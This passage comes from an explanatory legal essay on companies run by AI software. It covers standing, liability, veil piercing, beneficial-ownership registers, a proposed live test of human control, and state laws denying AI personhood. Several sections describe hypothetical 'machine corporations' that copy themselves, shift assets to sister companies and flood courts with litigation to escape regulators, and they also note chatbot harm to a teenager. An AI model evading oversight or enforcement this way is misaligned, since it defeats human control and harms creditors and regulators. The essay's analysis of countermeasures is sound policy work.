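PETA also failed as a next friend because it had not shown a significant relationship with Naruto, and because an animal cannot have a next friend unless Congress provides for one, according to The IP Law Blog's *No More Monkey Business* (2018). A different next friend might have met the first requirement. ABA Journal's *Monkey has no standing to assert copyright infringement in selfie case* reports that a primatologist who had studied Naruto since his birth began the case as a next friend but then dropped out.

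An AI's supporters would face the same obstacles. A user who had worked with one system for years might show a closer relationship than a campaign group could, but the federal rule on next friends covers minors and incompetent persons, not software. The finding on constitutional standing also offers them limited help, because the majority followed an earlier Ninth Circuit decision that it thought was wrong, and the third judge would have held that the court had no jurisdiction. At most, the case suggests that Congress could let someone sue in an AI's name.

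The end of the litigation shows the risk of relying on any next friend. After the appeal hearing went badly for PETA, the photographer settled by agreeing to give 25% of future gross revenue from the picture to charities that protect monkeys in Indonesia. The judges ruled anyway, criticised PETA for settling when it did, and awarded the defendants their legal fees. Naruto could not object to how PETA ran his case. An AI could at least produce an objection, but a judge would struggle to tell whether it came from the system or from whoever wrote the system's instructions.

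### AI as author or inventor

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, avoided these problems by suing in his own name. He wanted copyright and patent offices to record his machines as the creators of a picture and several inventions, with himself as the owner. He lost in the main American and British cases.

- In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the US Copyright Office's refusal to register the picture, because the Copyright Act requires a human author. The judges relied on how the Act works as a whole. For example, copyright belongs first to the author, and a machine cannot own property.
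- In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), another federal appeals court held that an inventor must be an "individual", which in the Patent Act means a human being.
- In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023), the UK Supreme Court reached the same result under the British statute. It also held that owning the machine did not make Thaler the owner of what it invented.

In the British case, Thaler relied on a version of accession, the rule that Fagan would apply to AI agents that create other agents. The court said the rule applies to tangible things and does not extend to inventions. Because software is also intangible, a British judge might hesitate to accept Fagan's proposal.

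These rulings cover only what "author" and "inventor" mean in particular statutes, though people sometimes cite them as holding that an AI cannot be a legal person. They still affect a software-controlled company. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, warns that code an agent writes from high-level prompts may have no copyright protection, and that the US patent office still requires a human who contributed enough to the invention. The storage LLC could sue a customer over an unpaid bill, but it might have no copyright claim against a competitor who copied code its software had written. In that case, it would have to rely on secrecy and contracts to protect the code.

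### Finding a lawyer and instructing one

The LLC cannot argue its own case. In *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), the US Supreme Court described the long-standing rule that "a corporation may appear in the federal courts only through licensed counsel". An association of prisoners wanted to sue without paying court fees, and the Court held 5–4 that only human beings can get that waiver. A software-run company with no money would therefore need to hire a lawyer and pay the filing fee to sue in federal court.

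Lower courts apply the rule to LLCs, including those with a single member, so a human figurehead who is not a lawyer cannot represent the company in federal court. Small-claims courts are often less strict, but this does not always help. In California, a corporation appears in small claims through a regular employee, officer or director, who must hold that position for some purpose besides going to court. A corporation managed by software and without staff would have nobody to send.

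A defendant in federal court usually has 21 days to answer after receiving the papers. If it does not, the claimant can ask for a default judgment, and the court will generally treat everything in the complaint as true except the amount of the loss. Ooki DAO lost its case by default in this way. Software that checks its messages every minute may be less likely to miss the deadline than a distracted owner, provided the papers reach it and it can pay a lawyer to respond.

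The lawyer then has to work out who the client is. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, the client is the company, acting through people with authority to speak for it. Since 2023 the model rules have also required lawyers to look into the facts of a case before accepting it and to keep doing so afterwards. For the storage LLC, a careful lawyer would ask to see the operating agreement, find out who deployed the program, and arrange a way to confirm that an instruction came from the program and not from someone who had stolen its password.

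The rules for lawyers who represent companies fit a zero-member LLC badly. A lawyer who learns that someone in a company is breaking the law in a way likely to harm the company substantially must normally report it to someone more senior, and if necessary to the company's highest authority. In a zero-member LLC, that authority would be the program that caused the concern, so the lawyer would have nobody inside the company to persuade. The lawyer could resign and, in some cases, tell outsiders.

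Settlement raises a similar difficulty, because the decision to settle belongs to the client. A lawyer who accepts an offer because the program approved it is relying on Bayern's theory that an operating agreement can make a program's output the company's decision. The other side may want a human or another company to guarantee the settlement.

If the case does not settle, the customer can require the LLC to choose a person to testify for it. The LLC could hire someone who did not see the events, but that person must learn what the company knows, which here would mean studying the program's logs. A judge who suspected that the witness had only memorised a summary could order the company to produce the logs.

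### Who pays when an AI causes harm

When an identifiable business deploys the software, that business is usually liable. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot said that customers could apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days of the ticket being issued. According to another page on the same website, the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

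This small-claims decision binds no other court, and the case was easy because the airline was solvent and plainly ran the chatbot. It shows that a company cannot easily deny responsibility for its software, but it does not help a claimant who cannot find a person or company behind it.

California's AB 316 applies the same idea to developers as well as users by stopping defendants from blaming an AI for acting on its own. But it removes one defence without creating a new kind of liability. Baker McKenzie notes that defendants can still contest causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and their share of the fault.

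Suppose the storage program wrongly deletes a Californian customer's files, and the customer sues both the LLC and the founder who wrote the program. Neither can use the defense that the program acted alone, but the customer must still prove a claim against each. This should be fairly simple against the LLC, since it promised to keep the files. The founder made no such promise, and could argue that nobody could have foreseen what the program would do five years and many versions later.

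Developers have tried broader defences. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes a wrongful-death suit in Florida against Character.AI, whose chatbot had talked for months with a fourteen-year-old boy before he killed himself. The company argued that the chatbot's words were speech that its users had a constitutional right to receive, and that it sold a service, not a product. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case on either ground, which let the boy's mother pursue the claim but did not establish that the company was liable.

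### When courts reach the owners

If the customer wins $600,000 and the storage LLC has only $50,000, the customer can't collect most of the judgment unless a court pierces the corporate veil and makes the owners pay. American courts generally require both that the owner treated the company as an extension of themselves and that respecting the company's separateness would lead to fraud or injustice. Typical evidence includes mixing personal and company money, and undercapitalisation, which means giving a company far too little money or insurance for the risks it takes.

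States differ in how much weight they give undercapitalisation. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi had badly injured a pedestrian in New York. The complaint alleged that the owner had split the business among ten corporations, each with two cabs and only the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. New York's highest court held that this was not enough to make the owner personally liable, and that raising the minimum insurance was a job for the legislature. In *Minton v. Cavaney* (1961), a girl had drowned in a swimming pool run by a company that had never had any substantial assets. California's highest court treated the lack of assets as a sufficient ground for disregarding the company's separate legal identity.

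These cases bear directly on Bryce Crawford's advice to give every AI agent its own LLC. Thirty agents in thirty thinly funded companies would closely resemble Carlton's taxi companies. In New York, the arrangement might protect the owner if the accounts were kept separate, but it would be riskier in California. Many courts decide whether to pierce the veil under the law of the state where the company was formed, which gives the owner another reason to choose that state carefully.

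A nominee owner does not necessarily protect the person behind the company. In *Freeman v. Complex Computing* (1997), a software developer held no shares in the company that sold his work, and a friend held them all. But the developer controlled the business, took most of its money and could buy the shares for $2,000. A federal appeals court treated him as the "equitable owner" and said a creditor could pursue him if he had used his control to commit a wrong. A founder who puts a program in charge but keeps the profits could face the same argument.

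Piercing the veil fails against a founder who has really left and takes nothing from the company. A zero-member LLC has no owner to reach, so the customer would need to show that the founder was careless in setting it up. When two LLCs own each other, piercing the veil of one leads only to the other, though that company may have some money.

### When a fine deters

Company law tolerates some unpaid judgments as a consequence of limited liability. The more serious problem is that a company with little to lose may find it profitable to break the law.

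Suppose a violation earns a company $1,000,000, the fine is $3,000,000, and the chance of being caught is 50%. The expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it, is $1,500,000. That is more than the violation earns, so a company that cares only about money will obey. If the authorities can reach only $250,000 of the company's assets, the expected fine falls to $125,000, and the company can expect to profit from breaking the law.

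| What the authorities can reach | Expected fine | Expected profit from the violation |
|---|---|---|
| The full $3,000,000 | $1,500,000 | A loss of $500,000 |
| $250,000, after the company has moved the $1,000,000 elsewhere | $125,000 | $875,000 |
| $1,250,000, because the $1,000,000 is still in the company | $625,000 | $375,000 |

Raising the fine to $30,000,000 would change nothing in the last two rows. Better detection would not be enough in the middle row, since a company certain to lose $250,000 would still be $750,000 ahead. If a company has a 50% chance of being caught, the authorities need to be able to collect at least $2,000,000. Compulsory insurance could provide that money, especially if the insurer charged careless companies more.

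In a company run by humans, the threat of prison can deter an offence when the expected fine is smaller than the gain. If an owner-manager would not accept a prison sentence for less than $20,000,000 and faces a 5% chance of one, that risk is equivalent to losing $1,000,000. Together with the expected fine of $125,000, it outweighs the gain. Nothing similar works on software, which, as Blycha and colleagues note, has no body or feelings to punish.

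Taking money from a company may still affect how the AI running it behaves. *How to Count AIs* relies on incentives and selection to make its proposed algorithmic corporations respond to liability. An AI that needs money to pursue its goals has a reason to avoid judgments against its company, and a company that keeps paying damages will eventually run out of money and stop operating. Both mechanisms depend on the company having enough to lose, so they work poorly when someone has deliberately set it up without assets. Selection also does not help the people whom failed companies have already harmed.

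### Companies that copy themselves

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2 December 2026) argues that software makes this problem much worse. It calls a company run by software a "machine corporation". In the paper's main scenario, as Markovic describes it, thousands of these companies register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one, the group files court challenges all at once, moves whatever assets the regulators could reach to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them.

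No human in the group can go to prison, so the worst that can happen to any one company is a fine or dissolution. A competitor with human managers also has to weigh the chance of prison. Prosecutors would also have trouble proving intent. In an ordinary company they look at what employees meant to do, but here they might have to search millions or billions of documents recording the software's reasoning, some of it in a form that people cannot read. Laws against AI personhood, which Hoel and Aguirre count in at least four American states, would not help because a machine corporation would be an ordinary company with software in charge.

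LoPucki had already made part of this argument in 2018, predicting that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and other antisocial activities. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, LoPucki explains how they would survive. Forming a company took as little as an hour and $70 in some places, so a program could set up a copy abroad and close the original before a court reached it. Hoel and Aguirre add the coordinated litigation and the comparison with human competitors.

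Hoel (2026) writes in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* that an AI running a company inherits all the company's rights, including the right to spend money on elections. In law those rights stay with the company. The difference matters because a state can dissolve a company, and *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that this power is in effect an off-switch that already exists. Dissolution ends the company, but it does not turn off the software, which may be running a dozen others.

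### Freezing and following the assets

Courts have tools against each part of the scenario, and their tools for recovering transferred money are fairly good. If the first company gives $1,000,000 to a sister company for nothing while it cannot pay its debts, creditors in most American states can recover the money from the sister, usually for up to four years after the transfer. They do not have to prove what the software intended if the company was insolvent and did not get reasonable value in return.

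Freezing money is better than recovering it, because a freeze stops the money from leaving. English courts can freeze a defendant's assets worldwide before trial and without warning, and a bank that knows of the order must comply. The courts can also act against unidentified defendants. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), an insurer had paid hackers about $950,000 in bitcoin, and the High Court granted an injunction over the part that investigators had traced to an exchange.

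American federal courts are more limited. Under *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), they generally cannot freeze a defendant's unrelated assets before judgment when the plaintiff is only owed money, although state attachment laws sometimes allow it and several government agencies have wider powers. The larger problem everywhere is speed. A judge might grant an urgent freeze in a day, but software can move crypto-assets in seconds and may detect the investigation first. A freeze works best against assets in a bank, at an exchange, or in tokens whose issuer can block them, and is much less effective against coins that only the program's own key can move.

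Copying the company is harder to deal with. A new company that buys an old one's business does not normally take on its debts. Courts make exceptions if the new company is a "mere continuation" of the old one or if the purpose of the sale was to escape creditors. Many judges test for continuation by asking whether the two companies have the same owners and directors. Two companies run by the same software but with different nominees could fail that test even though the business had not changed. A judge could close most of this gap by treating control by the same program as equivalent to having the same owners and directors. Until then, creditors can still invoke the exception for sales meant to escape them.

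### What mass litigation would cost

The cost of suing makes a flood of lawsuits by these companies less of a threat. At roughly $400 a case, filing 1,000 federal lawsuits would cost $400,000 before lawyers' fees. Under the rule in *Rowland*, each case also needs a licensed lawyer, so there is an accountable person in every case even when the company has none. Software can draft the papers almost for free, but a human lawyer must sign them, and by signing confirms having made a reasonable inquiry into the facts. Judges can fine lawyers who file baseless claims, and state authorities can take away their licences.

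Filing a challenge does not usually stop enforcement, so the company has to persuade a judge to order a pause. Judges can also combine similar cases, or decide one and apply the result to the rest. Bankruptcy is the main exception, because a petition automatically stops most creditors from pursuing their claims. A group of companies could use this to delay private claimants for months. It would gain less against regulators, who can generally continue cases that enforce public-safety and similar laws, though they may have to wait to collect money.

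### Charging the people behind the software

The claim that nobody can go to prison is strongest when no human has controlled the companies for some time. Until then, prosecutors have someone to charge. Under federal law, a person who wilfully causes something else to commit an offence is as guilty as if they had committed it directly, so a founder who sets up a thousand companies to defraud people is guilty even if a program sends the invoices.

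Some offences do not require intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a company warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem but did not. He was fined $250. The same reasoning would apply to an owner who can switch off a program that keeps breaking food or drug laws. It does not fit a founder who has irrevocably given up control. Such a founder may be guilty only of launching the program recklessly.

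Hoel and Aguirre are right to worry about evidence for crimes that require proof of a particular intent, but many fines for breaking safety, tax or licensing rules do not depend on intent. Investigators also have AI tools for searching documents, and a complete log of a program's reasoning would be more than they normally have for a human manager. The volume of the logs therefore matters less than whether they show how the program really decided. A company could also delete the logs, but courts already punish parties who destroy evidence.

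Courts can also stop software by giving orders to the businesses it depends on. Baker McKenzie describes a case in which an online marketplace sued the developer of an AI agent that browsed and shopped for customers. The trial judge ordered the developer to keep the agent off the marketplace's password-protected pages, but the order is on hold during an appeal. Such an order works if the developer can control the agent. For a program its developer no longer controls, the useful targets are the server company and the supplier of the AI model, which may be in contempt of court if they knowingly help the program violate the order.

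### Dissolution and human-run shell companies

The state can punish a company in more ways than Hoel and Aguirre's scenario suggests. *Cruel and Unusual Corporate Punishment* (Wagner, 2019) lists confiscation of assets, exclusion from government contracts, closure of premises and independent monitors, with dissolution as the last resort. For a software-run company, the most useful measure may be a monitor, or a court-appointed receiver who takes over the business, because a human would then be in charge. The receiver would need the program's keys and passwords, because without them the software would continue to run the business even though the receiver had legal control.

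Courts use dissolution sparingly against businesses run by humans. A casebook on the open-textbook platform H2O contrasts two examples. Delaware's Court of Chancery cancelled the LLCs behind the website Backpage in 2018 because they had "abandoned the responsibilities" that came with their status. In 2024 a New York judge found extensive fraud in Donald Trump's businesses but declined to dissolve them because there was little risk of further fraud. The same reasoning would favor dissolving a software-run company with thousands of duplicates, where the risk of repetition is obvious. But dissolving the duplicates one at a time could take years, and new ones might appear faster than the court could close them.

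People already use some of these methods, such as mass litigation through nearly empty companies, without any AI. *Patent Troll SLAPPs Lawyer For Saying His Shell Companies Never Pay Up* (Masnick, 2026) describes companies linked to one patent owner and to more than 1,300 patent lawsuits. In an account that Masnick quotes, each company holds a single patent, sues many businesses and offers to settle for less than the roughly $50,000 it would cost a business to begin defending the case.

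So copying makes a familiar abuse faster and larger in scale, but the absence of a human would be new. The patent owner later sued a lawyer who had said that his shell companies never pay what they owe. She won, and the court could order him to pay her because he was an identifiable person. If software had been running those companies with no human behind them, she could have pursued only the companies.

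## Finding companies with no human in charge

A company run by software may have no human controller, and its paperwork may not reveal this. LoPucki calls this the detection problem. A state that wants to regulate such companies first has to identify them. A patent owner who hides behind shell companies is a person whom somebody may eventually find, whereas a company run by software may have no such person behind it.

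The best method LoPucki can suggest is to make every company name its beneficial owners, which international bodies already recommend to combat criminal shell companies. A company under software control would then have to admit it or falsely name a human, whom investigators could question. LoPucki cites *The Puppet Masters*, a 2011 study of corruption, which found that front men usually confess when the police come.

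People who act for an AI may be less useful witnesses than people who act for a human criminal. A criminal's front man can often name the boss, but a courier who thinks the client is a family firm doesn't know of any wrongdoing to confess. A nominee who does confess may only be able to identify a server account.

### What company records contain

The easiest name to find is that of the incorporator, the person or business that asks the state to form the company. The incorporator is often a corporate service provider, which forms companies for customers, so the registry may never deal with the customer. Some providers also sell shelf companies, and when LoPucki was writing, American law did not require them to record the buyers.

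An investigator can learn more from the names of a company's directors and shareholders, but the directors can be nominees and the shareholders can be other companies. A shareholder list from one country may include companies from two more countries, and those countries may never have collected the names of those companies' owners.

Beneficial owners are the hardest to identify because a person can control a company without owning its shares. A shareholder may obey someone else out of loyalty or fear. A bank can also sell an investor a contract that tracks a company's share price, buy the shares to cover its own risk, and vote them as the investor wishes.

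Delaware receives the incorporator's name and address, the name of an agent for court papers and, usually, a director's name in the annual report. The company must also give its agent the name of a human contact. None of these people has to know who controls the company. LoPucki named no director in the report he filed for BA 230 Corporation, which he had formed without a board. In August 2017 the state's website still listed the company as in good standing.

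In experiments that LoPucki describes, the political scientist J.C. Sharman and colleagues sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 corporate service providers in 181 countries. Almost half the providers did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. In an earlier test, Sharman formed a Nevada corporation and opened an online account for it at one of the five largest US banks, using a scan of a driver's licence with an old address. Providers may have become stricter since then, but LoPucki thinks this would make little difference, because a founder can skip the provider and file directly with a state.

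### American ownership reports after the exemption

In 2018 LoPucki did not consider disclosure of beneficial owners a viable reform in the United States. But Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021, and from 2024 its reporting rule required companies to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, who owned and controlled them. The rule covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*.

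In March 2025 the U.S. Treasury exempted every American company from reporting its beneficial owners. That left about 20,000 foreign companies still covered by the rule, roughly 0.06% of the original number. On 11 August 2026 the Treasury announced in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete the information Americans had already reported. It described the rule as a burden on millions of law-abiding business owners.

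Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October to restore the rule and stop the deletion. Oregon leads the suit, and according to its press release, *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration's Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (Nguyen, 2026), the exemption makes the Act nearly useless. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that the exemption still applies during the case and that it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting data.

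The remaining reports would be little help in finding a company run by software. A foreign company has to report only if it registers to do business in the United States, and even then it does not have to name American owners. A Marshall Islands company whose only owner is American could therefore file a report that names no owner. A company with no human owner or manager could file the same report, and FinCEN could not tell the two apart.

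Other American records fill only part of the gap. Most states collect some names, such as those of officers or LLC managers, but *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, warns that these people may not control the company. The GAO recommended that the Treasury look for ways to address the risk, but the Treasury disagreed.

The IRS has a more useful name on file, because a company's responsible party must control its money. But a company with several such people can choose which one to name, and federal law keeps tax records confidential. Banks must still identify the people behind a new corporate customer, though they no longer have to verify them again for every new account, according to Gagnon's *FinCEN eases beneficial ownership verification for financial institutions*.

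### Identity checks in the United Kingdom

Britain has moved in the opposite direction. Since 18 November 2025, nobody has been able to form a company until its directors prove their identity to the registrar, Companies House, or to a firm it has authorised. Each person with significant control (PSC) must do the same within 14 days. Under Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), a PSC can be someone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove directors, or influences key decisions without owning anything. A programmer who keeps steering the software that runs a company might therefore be a PSC.

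By 11 November 2026, 88.1% of companies had met the identity verification requirements tied to their annual filing, and another 11.4% were on a route to compliance or enforcement, according to Salvador's *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (2026). The checks have also led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). The Insolvency Service announced the first prosecutions in September in *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026).

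The identity checks have gaps, however. Miller (2025), in *Company directors to provide identity verification from November*, reported that checks would start later for companies that serve as directors or as members of LLPs, and for the officers of companies that control other companies. This delay affected LLPs with two corporate members, a structure that Bayern and colleagues thought might last under software control. People who file documents on a company's behalf will not have to verify their identity before the end of 2027, according to the accountancy firm PKF Francis Clark (2026).

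### Why a verified name does not prove control

Even identity checks with full coverage would not show who is in charge of a company, because a paid nominee can pass them truthfully. *Companies House identity verification* (2025), guidance from the accountancy body ACCA, sums up the purpose of the check as "Is this person who they say they are?"

Suppose Maxwell's storage service becomes a British company, and its only director and shareholder proves her identity. The company's entry in the register would be the same whether she can switch the program off or has given away the passwords and signs whatever it produces.

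The rules on people with significant control (PSCs) require a company to report who controls it, but the identity check does not test whether that report is true. A company can also state that it has no PSC. This is usually innocent; for example, five unrelated shareholders with 20% each may all fall below the ownership threshold.

Identity checks are still worthwhile because they make stolen and invented identities harder to use. They also give investigators a real person to question, which LoPucki's method requires. He would also have governments assess whether the named person plausibly owns the business. For example, officials would have reason to phone a pensioner with no technical help who supposedly directs a software company making 10,000 trades a day.

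### International standards and the missing category

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the main international standards against money laundering. These standards require countries to ensure that their authorities can promptly get accurate information about who owns and controls a company. LoPucki points out that under the FATF definition a beneficial owner is always a natural person, because the definition assumes that a human ultimately controls every company. The definition has no category for a company that nobody controls.

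Under the European Union's 2015 directive on ownership registers, a company that cannot identify its beneficial owner records its senior managers instead. This makes sense for a company with thousands of small shareholders, but a software-run company could also comply by truthfully naming a manager who only signs documents.

Access to these registers has narrowed too. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down the general public's right to search them, and 2024 legislation gives access to people who can show a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating money laundering.

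A country's rating under the international standards can also be out of date. FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the United States from "non compliant" to "largely compliant" on company ownership. The FACT Coalition, a campaign group, attributes the upgrade to reforms that included the Corporate Transparency Act, so the country may lose that rating at its next evaluation because of the exemption.

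In a separate review, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found the United States only partially compliant on the availability of ownership information. The OECD called the definition of beneficial owner in American tax filings "deficient", according to *OECD Asks US To Fix Beneficial Ownership Transparency* (Pinner, 2026). The United States must report on its progress by 31 March 2027, according to a lawyer's LinkedIn note that Family Wealth Report quotes.

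Markovic reports Hoel and Aguirre's suggestion that updated FATF standards could cut software-run companies off from banks. The update would first have to specify what banks should do when a customer truthfully says that no human is in control.

### Warning signs

No register reliably records who controls a company, so an assessor has to infer it from other evidence. In the last column of the table, "source" means a published work describes the pattern or the concern behind it, and "inference" means the sign is based only on reasoning. The innocent explanations and the suggested records are also inferences.

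| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Record that would settle it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies own each other | A business group bought stakes in its own members over many years | The full ownership chart and both operating agreements | Source: Bayern's cross-ownership design |
| The agreement defers to software and nobody can amend it | The backers of a grant fund want fixed rules that no member can bend | The amendment clause, and a list of who holds the passwords and keys | Source: Bayern's blocked agreement |
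| One person appears across many companies | The person works for a corporate service provider | The contract of appointment, and instructions the person has given or refused | Source: LoPucki on nominees and service providers |
| No human can answer questions or stop operations | The owner is ill, or a contractor runs the computers | The result of a live control test | Source: LoPucki for the questions; inference for the stopping |
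| The company makes decisions at machine speed, day and night | It is an online shop or a trading firm | Spending limits that a human set, and a log of changes to them | Inference |
| Sister companies appear quickly | A developer puts each building in its own LLC | Each company's contracts, bank statements and business purpose | Source: Yampolskiy and Markovic |
| Assets leave when a claim arrives | The company is repaying a loan on schedule | Dated papers showing when somebody agreed the transfer, and the price | Source: Markovic |

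None of these works tested the signs on companies known to be controlled by software, so nobody knows how well they work. Machine speed is probably the weakest sign, because Andon Market and the cap seller with 80 agents might both show it even though they have humans behind them. The strongest sign is that no human can stop operations, because it bears most directly on whether a human is in control.

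Several signs together can still have an innocent cause. An entrepreneur who follows Bryce Crawford's advice and gives each of thirty agents its own LLC will appear across many companies that were formed quickly and trade all night. An entrepreneur who reviews the results and can cut off every agent is still supervising all thirty.

Rapid company formation is more worrying when the companies are disposable. Yampolskiy describes a "suicidal corporation", which another company creates to perform a task, possibly an illegal one, and which then ceases to exist. *How to Count AIs* argues that AI systems probably would not set up huge numbers of companies, because each costs money to register and fund, and splitting a business makes it harder to run. But the law lets many LLCs start with almost no capital, which weakens this argument.

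The algorithmic corporations the article proposes would leave better evidence. Each would sign its actions with cryptographic keys, so an investigator could trace a bad payment back through every grant of authority to the master key and the human owner. The signatures would show which key authorised the payment, but not whether a human was watching.

### Screening 2.3 million companies

Delaware has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, according to Quinn. Suppose that 1,000 of them have no human in charge, though the true number could be zero.

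The state starts with an automated search of its records. Suppose the search finds 95% of the true cases and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary companies. It would then flag 950 of the 1,000 true cases and about 46,000 of the 2,299,000 ordinary companies, so only about one flagged company in 49 would be a true case.

The state then sends the flagged companies written questions and asks for documents. Suppose this check catches 90% of the flagged companies that have no human in charge and wrongly flags 1% of those that do, and that its errors are independent of the search's errors.

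| Stage | True cases remaining | Ordinary companies remaining | Share that are true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 1,000 | 2,299,000 | 0.04% |
| After the register search | 950 | About 46,000 | 2% |
| After the written questions | 855 | About 460 | 65% |

Quick checks should come first so that fewer companies need the slow ones. If an official needs two hours to review each set of answers, reviewing those from the flagged companies would take about 94,000 hours, while reviewing answers from every company in Delaware would take 4.6 million.

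Consequences should also become more serious only as the evidence improves. A flag from the register search justifies only a letter. If banks closed the accounts of every flagged company, they would hurt about 46,000 ordinary businesses to reach 950 companies with no human in charge. Even after both checks, about a third of the remaining companies are ordinary, so dissolving them all would be indefensible.

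The result depends heavily on the assumption that the two checks are independent. Suppose both react to the same thing, such as heavy use of automation, and the written questions wrongly flag 30% of the ordinary companies that reach them. Nearly 13,800 ordinary companies then remain, and only about one flagged company in 17 is a true case. The written questions should therefore cover something the search cannot detect, such as who can amend the operating agreement.

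The share of true cases also falls if there are fewer to find. If the state had 100 companies with no human in charge, the two independent checks would leave about 86 of them and 460 ordinary companies, so roughly one in six of the remaining companies would be a true case.

In the main example, the two checks miss 145 of the 1,000 true cases. A 95% success rate is optimistic for a search of Delaware's records, which contain little about who controls a company, and the rate would fall as founders learned which signs the state looked for. Officials could estimate how many cases they were missing by fully examining a few hundred randomly chosen companies, including ones the search had not flagged.

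### A live test of control

Applying both checks leaves about 1,315 companies, few enough for officials to examine individually. Officials would learn the most by asking the named human to explain what the company is doing and then to stop it. No regulator appears to run such a test, so the following design is only a suggestion.

1. The examiner gives the named person a day or two of notice and confirms their identity in person.
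2. The examiner picks five recent transactions and asks the person to explain them. The person can look at company records but should answer in their own words, without software supplying the answers.
3. The examiner chooses an activity that can stop safely, such as outgoing payments, and asks the person to halt it. The person should do this by cutting off the software's access at the bank or server company, because a program that pauses when someone asks it to may simply be cooperating.
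4. The examiner checks with the bank that a small payment due during the pause did not go out.
5. The person lowers the software's spending limit, perhaps from $5,000 to $1,000, and restarts it. A week later, the examiner checks that the new limit is still in force.

Examiners should not expect perfect recall. The cap seller may know nothing about a particular order placed by one of 80 agents, but he should be able to find out why the agent placed it and stop it from placing another. An owner who has forgotten a password should get a second try. If nobody attends, the company may have no human in charge, or its only owner may have died.

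A well-prepared nominee could pass this test by learning the business and keeping the right passwords. The test shows that a person can stop the software, but not that they would when it mattered. The examiner should also check whether the nominee's contract penalizes refusals and ask for evidence of past ones.

A bank could make the test a condition of keeping an account, and a judge could order something similar during a lawsuit. Companies House can already ask for evidence to support a suspicious filing, but it would probably need new legislation to require someone to halt a business while officials watch. Delaware would also need a new statute. Officials could first try the test on businesses whose backers are public, such as Andon Market, to find out how often honest owners fail it.

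## Legal limits on AI control of companies

A live control test is useful only if the law lets officials act when somebody fails it. A court can dissolve a Wyoming DAO LLC that no human controls, but most company statutes contain no such rule. American legislators have put more effort into the question of whether an AI can be a legal person.

### State laws that deny AI personhood

Idaho passed the first state law denying legal personhood to AI in 2022. Under the statute, artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), a law-review article, reports that the bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, had warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. North Dakota passed a similar law in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according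 to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). All three laws prevent government bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

On 28 April 2026, Tennessee changed the definition of "person" in its state code to exclude artificial intelligence, algorithms, programs and "any type of machine", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists the appointment of AI chief executives as one reason for the bill.

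None of this wording clearly affects an ordinary company run by software. Suppose Maxwell's storage LLC sues an Idaho customer for $40,000, and the customer replies that Idaho does not recognise AI as a person. The claimant is the LLC, which is a person under the company statute regardless of who or what makes its decisions, so the suit does not depend on Idaho recognising the program as a person.

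The customer could make a better argument if the LLC had no members. Kurki thinks that software in complete and irrevocable control of such a company would be a legal person. If he is right, a court that let the company continue would arguably be granting personhood to an AI, which Idaho forbids. The argument is weaker if a human can take back control, so it applies to the zero-member LLC and perhaps to the cross-owned pair, but barely to a company with one cooperative owner.

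The same states' company laws suit software fairly well. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have adopted versions of the uniform LLC act, which gives the strongest support to Bayern's argument for memberless companies. Tennessee still lets a decentralised organisation choose management by smart contract, so a program there may be able to run a company even though it is certainly not a legal person.

More laws of this kind may follow. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts bills in twelve states since 2022, including the four that passed. Oklahoma's House approved one by 94 to 2 in March 2026. In September, Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel proposed another, which would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

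Critics mostly object that the laws settle too much. The Regulatory Review's article calls them premature and too categorical, and the forum post argues that legislators cannot decide by statute whether a machine is conscious. Those are reasonable objections to a permanent declaration about AI's moral status. But AI systems can already help to make contracts without being persons, as Chesterman points out, so the laws do little to harm commerce or to restrict software that works through a company.

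### Ohio's bill on office and property

Some bills go further. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, AI systems could not "be designated, appointed, or serve as any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a legal entity, and any such appointment would be void. They also could not own or hold title to property, including bank accounts and digital assets.

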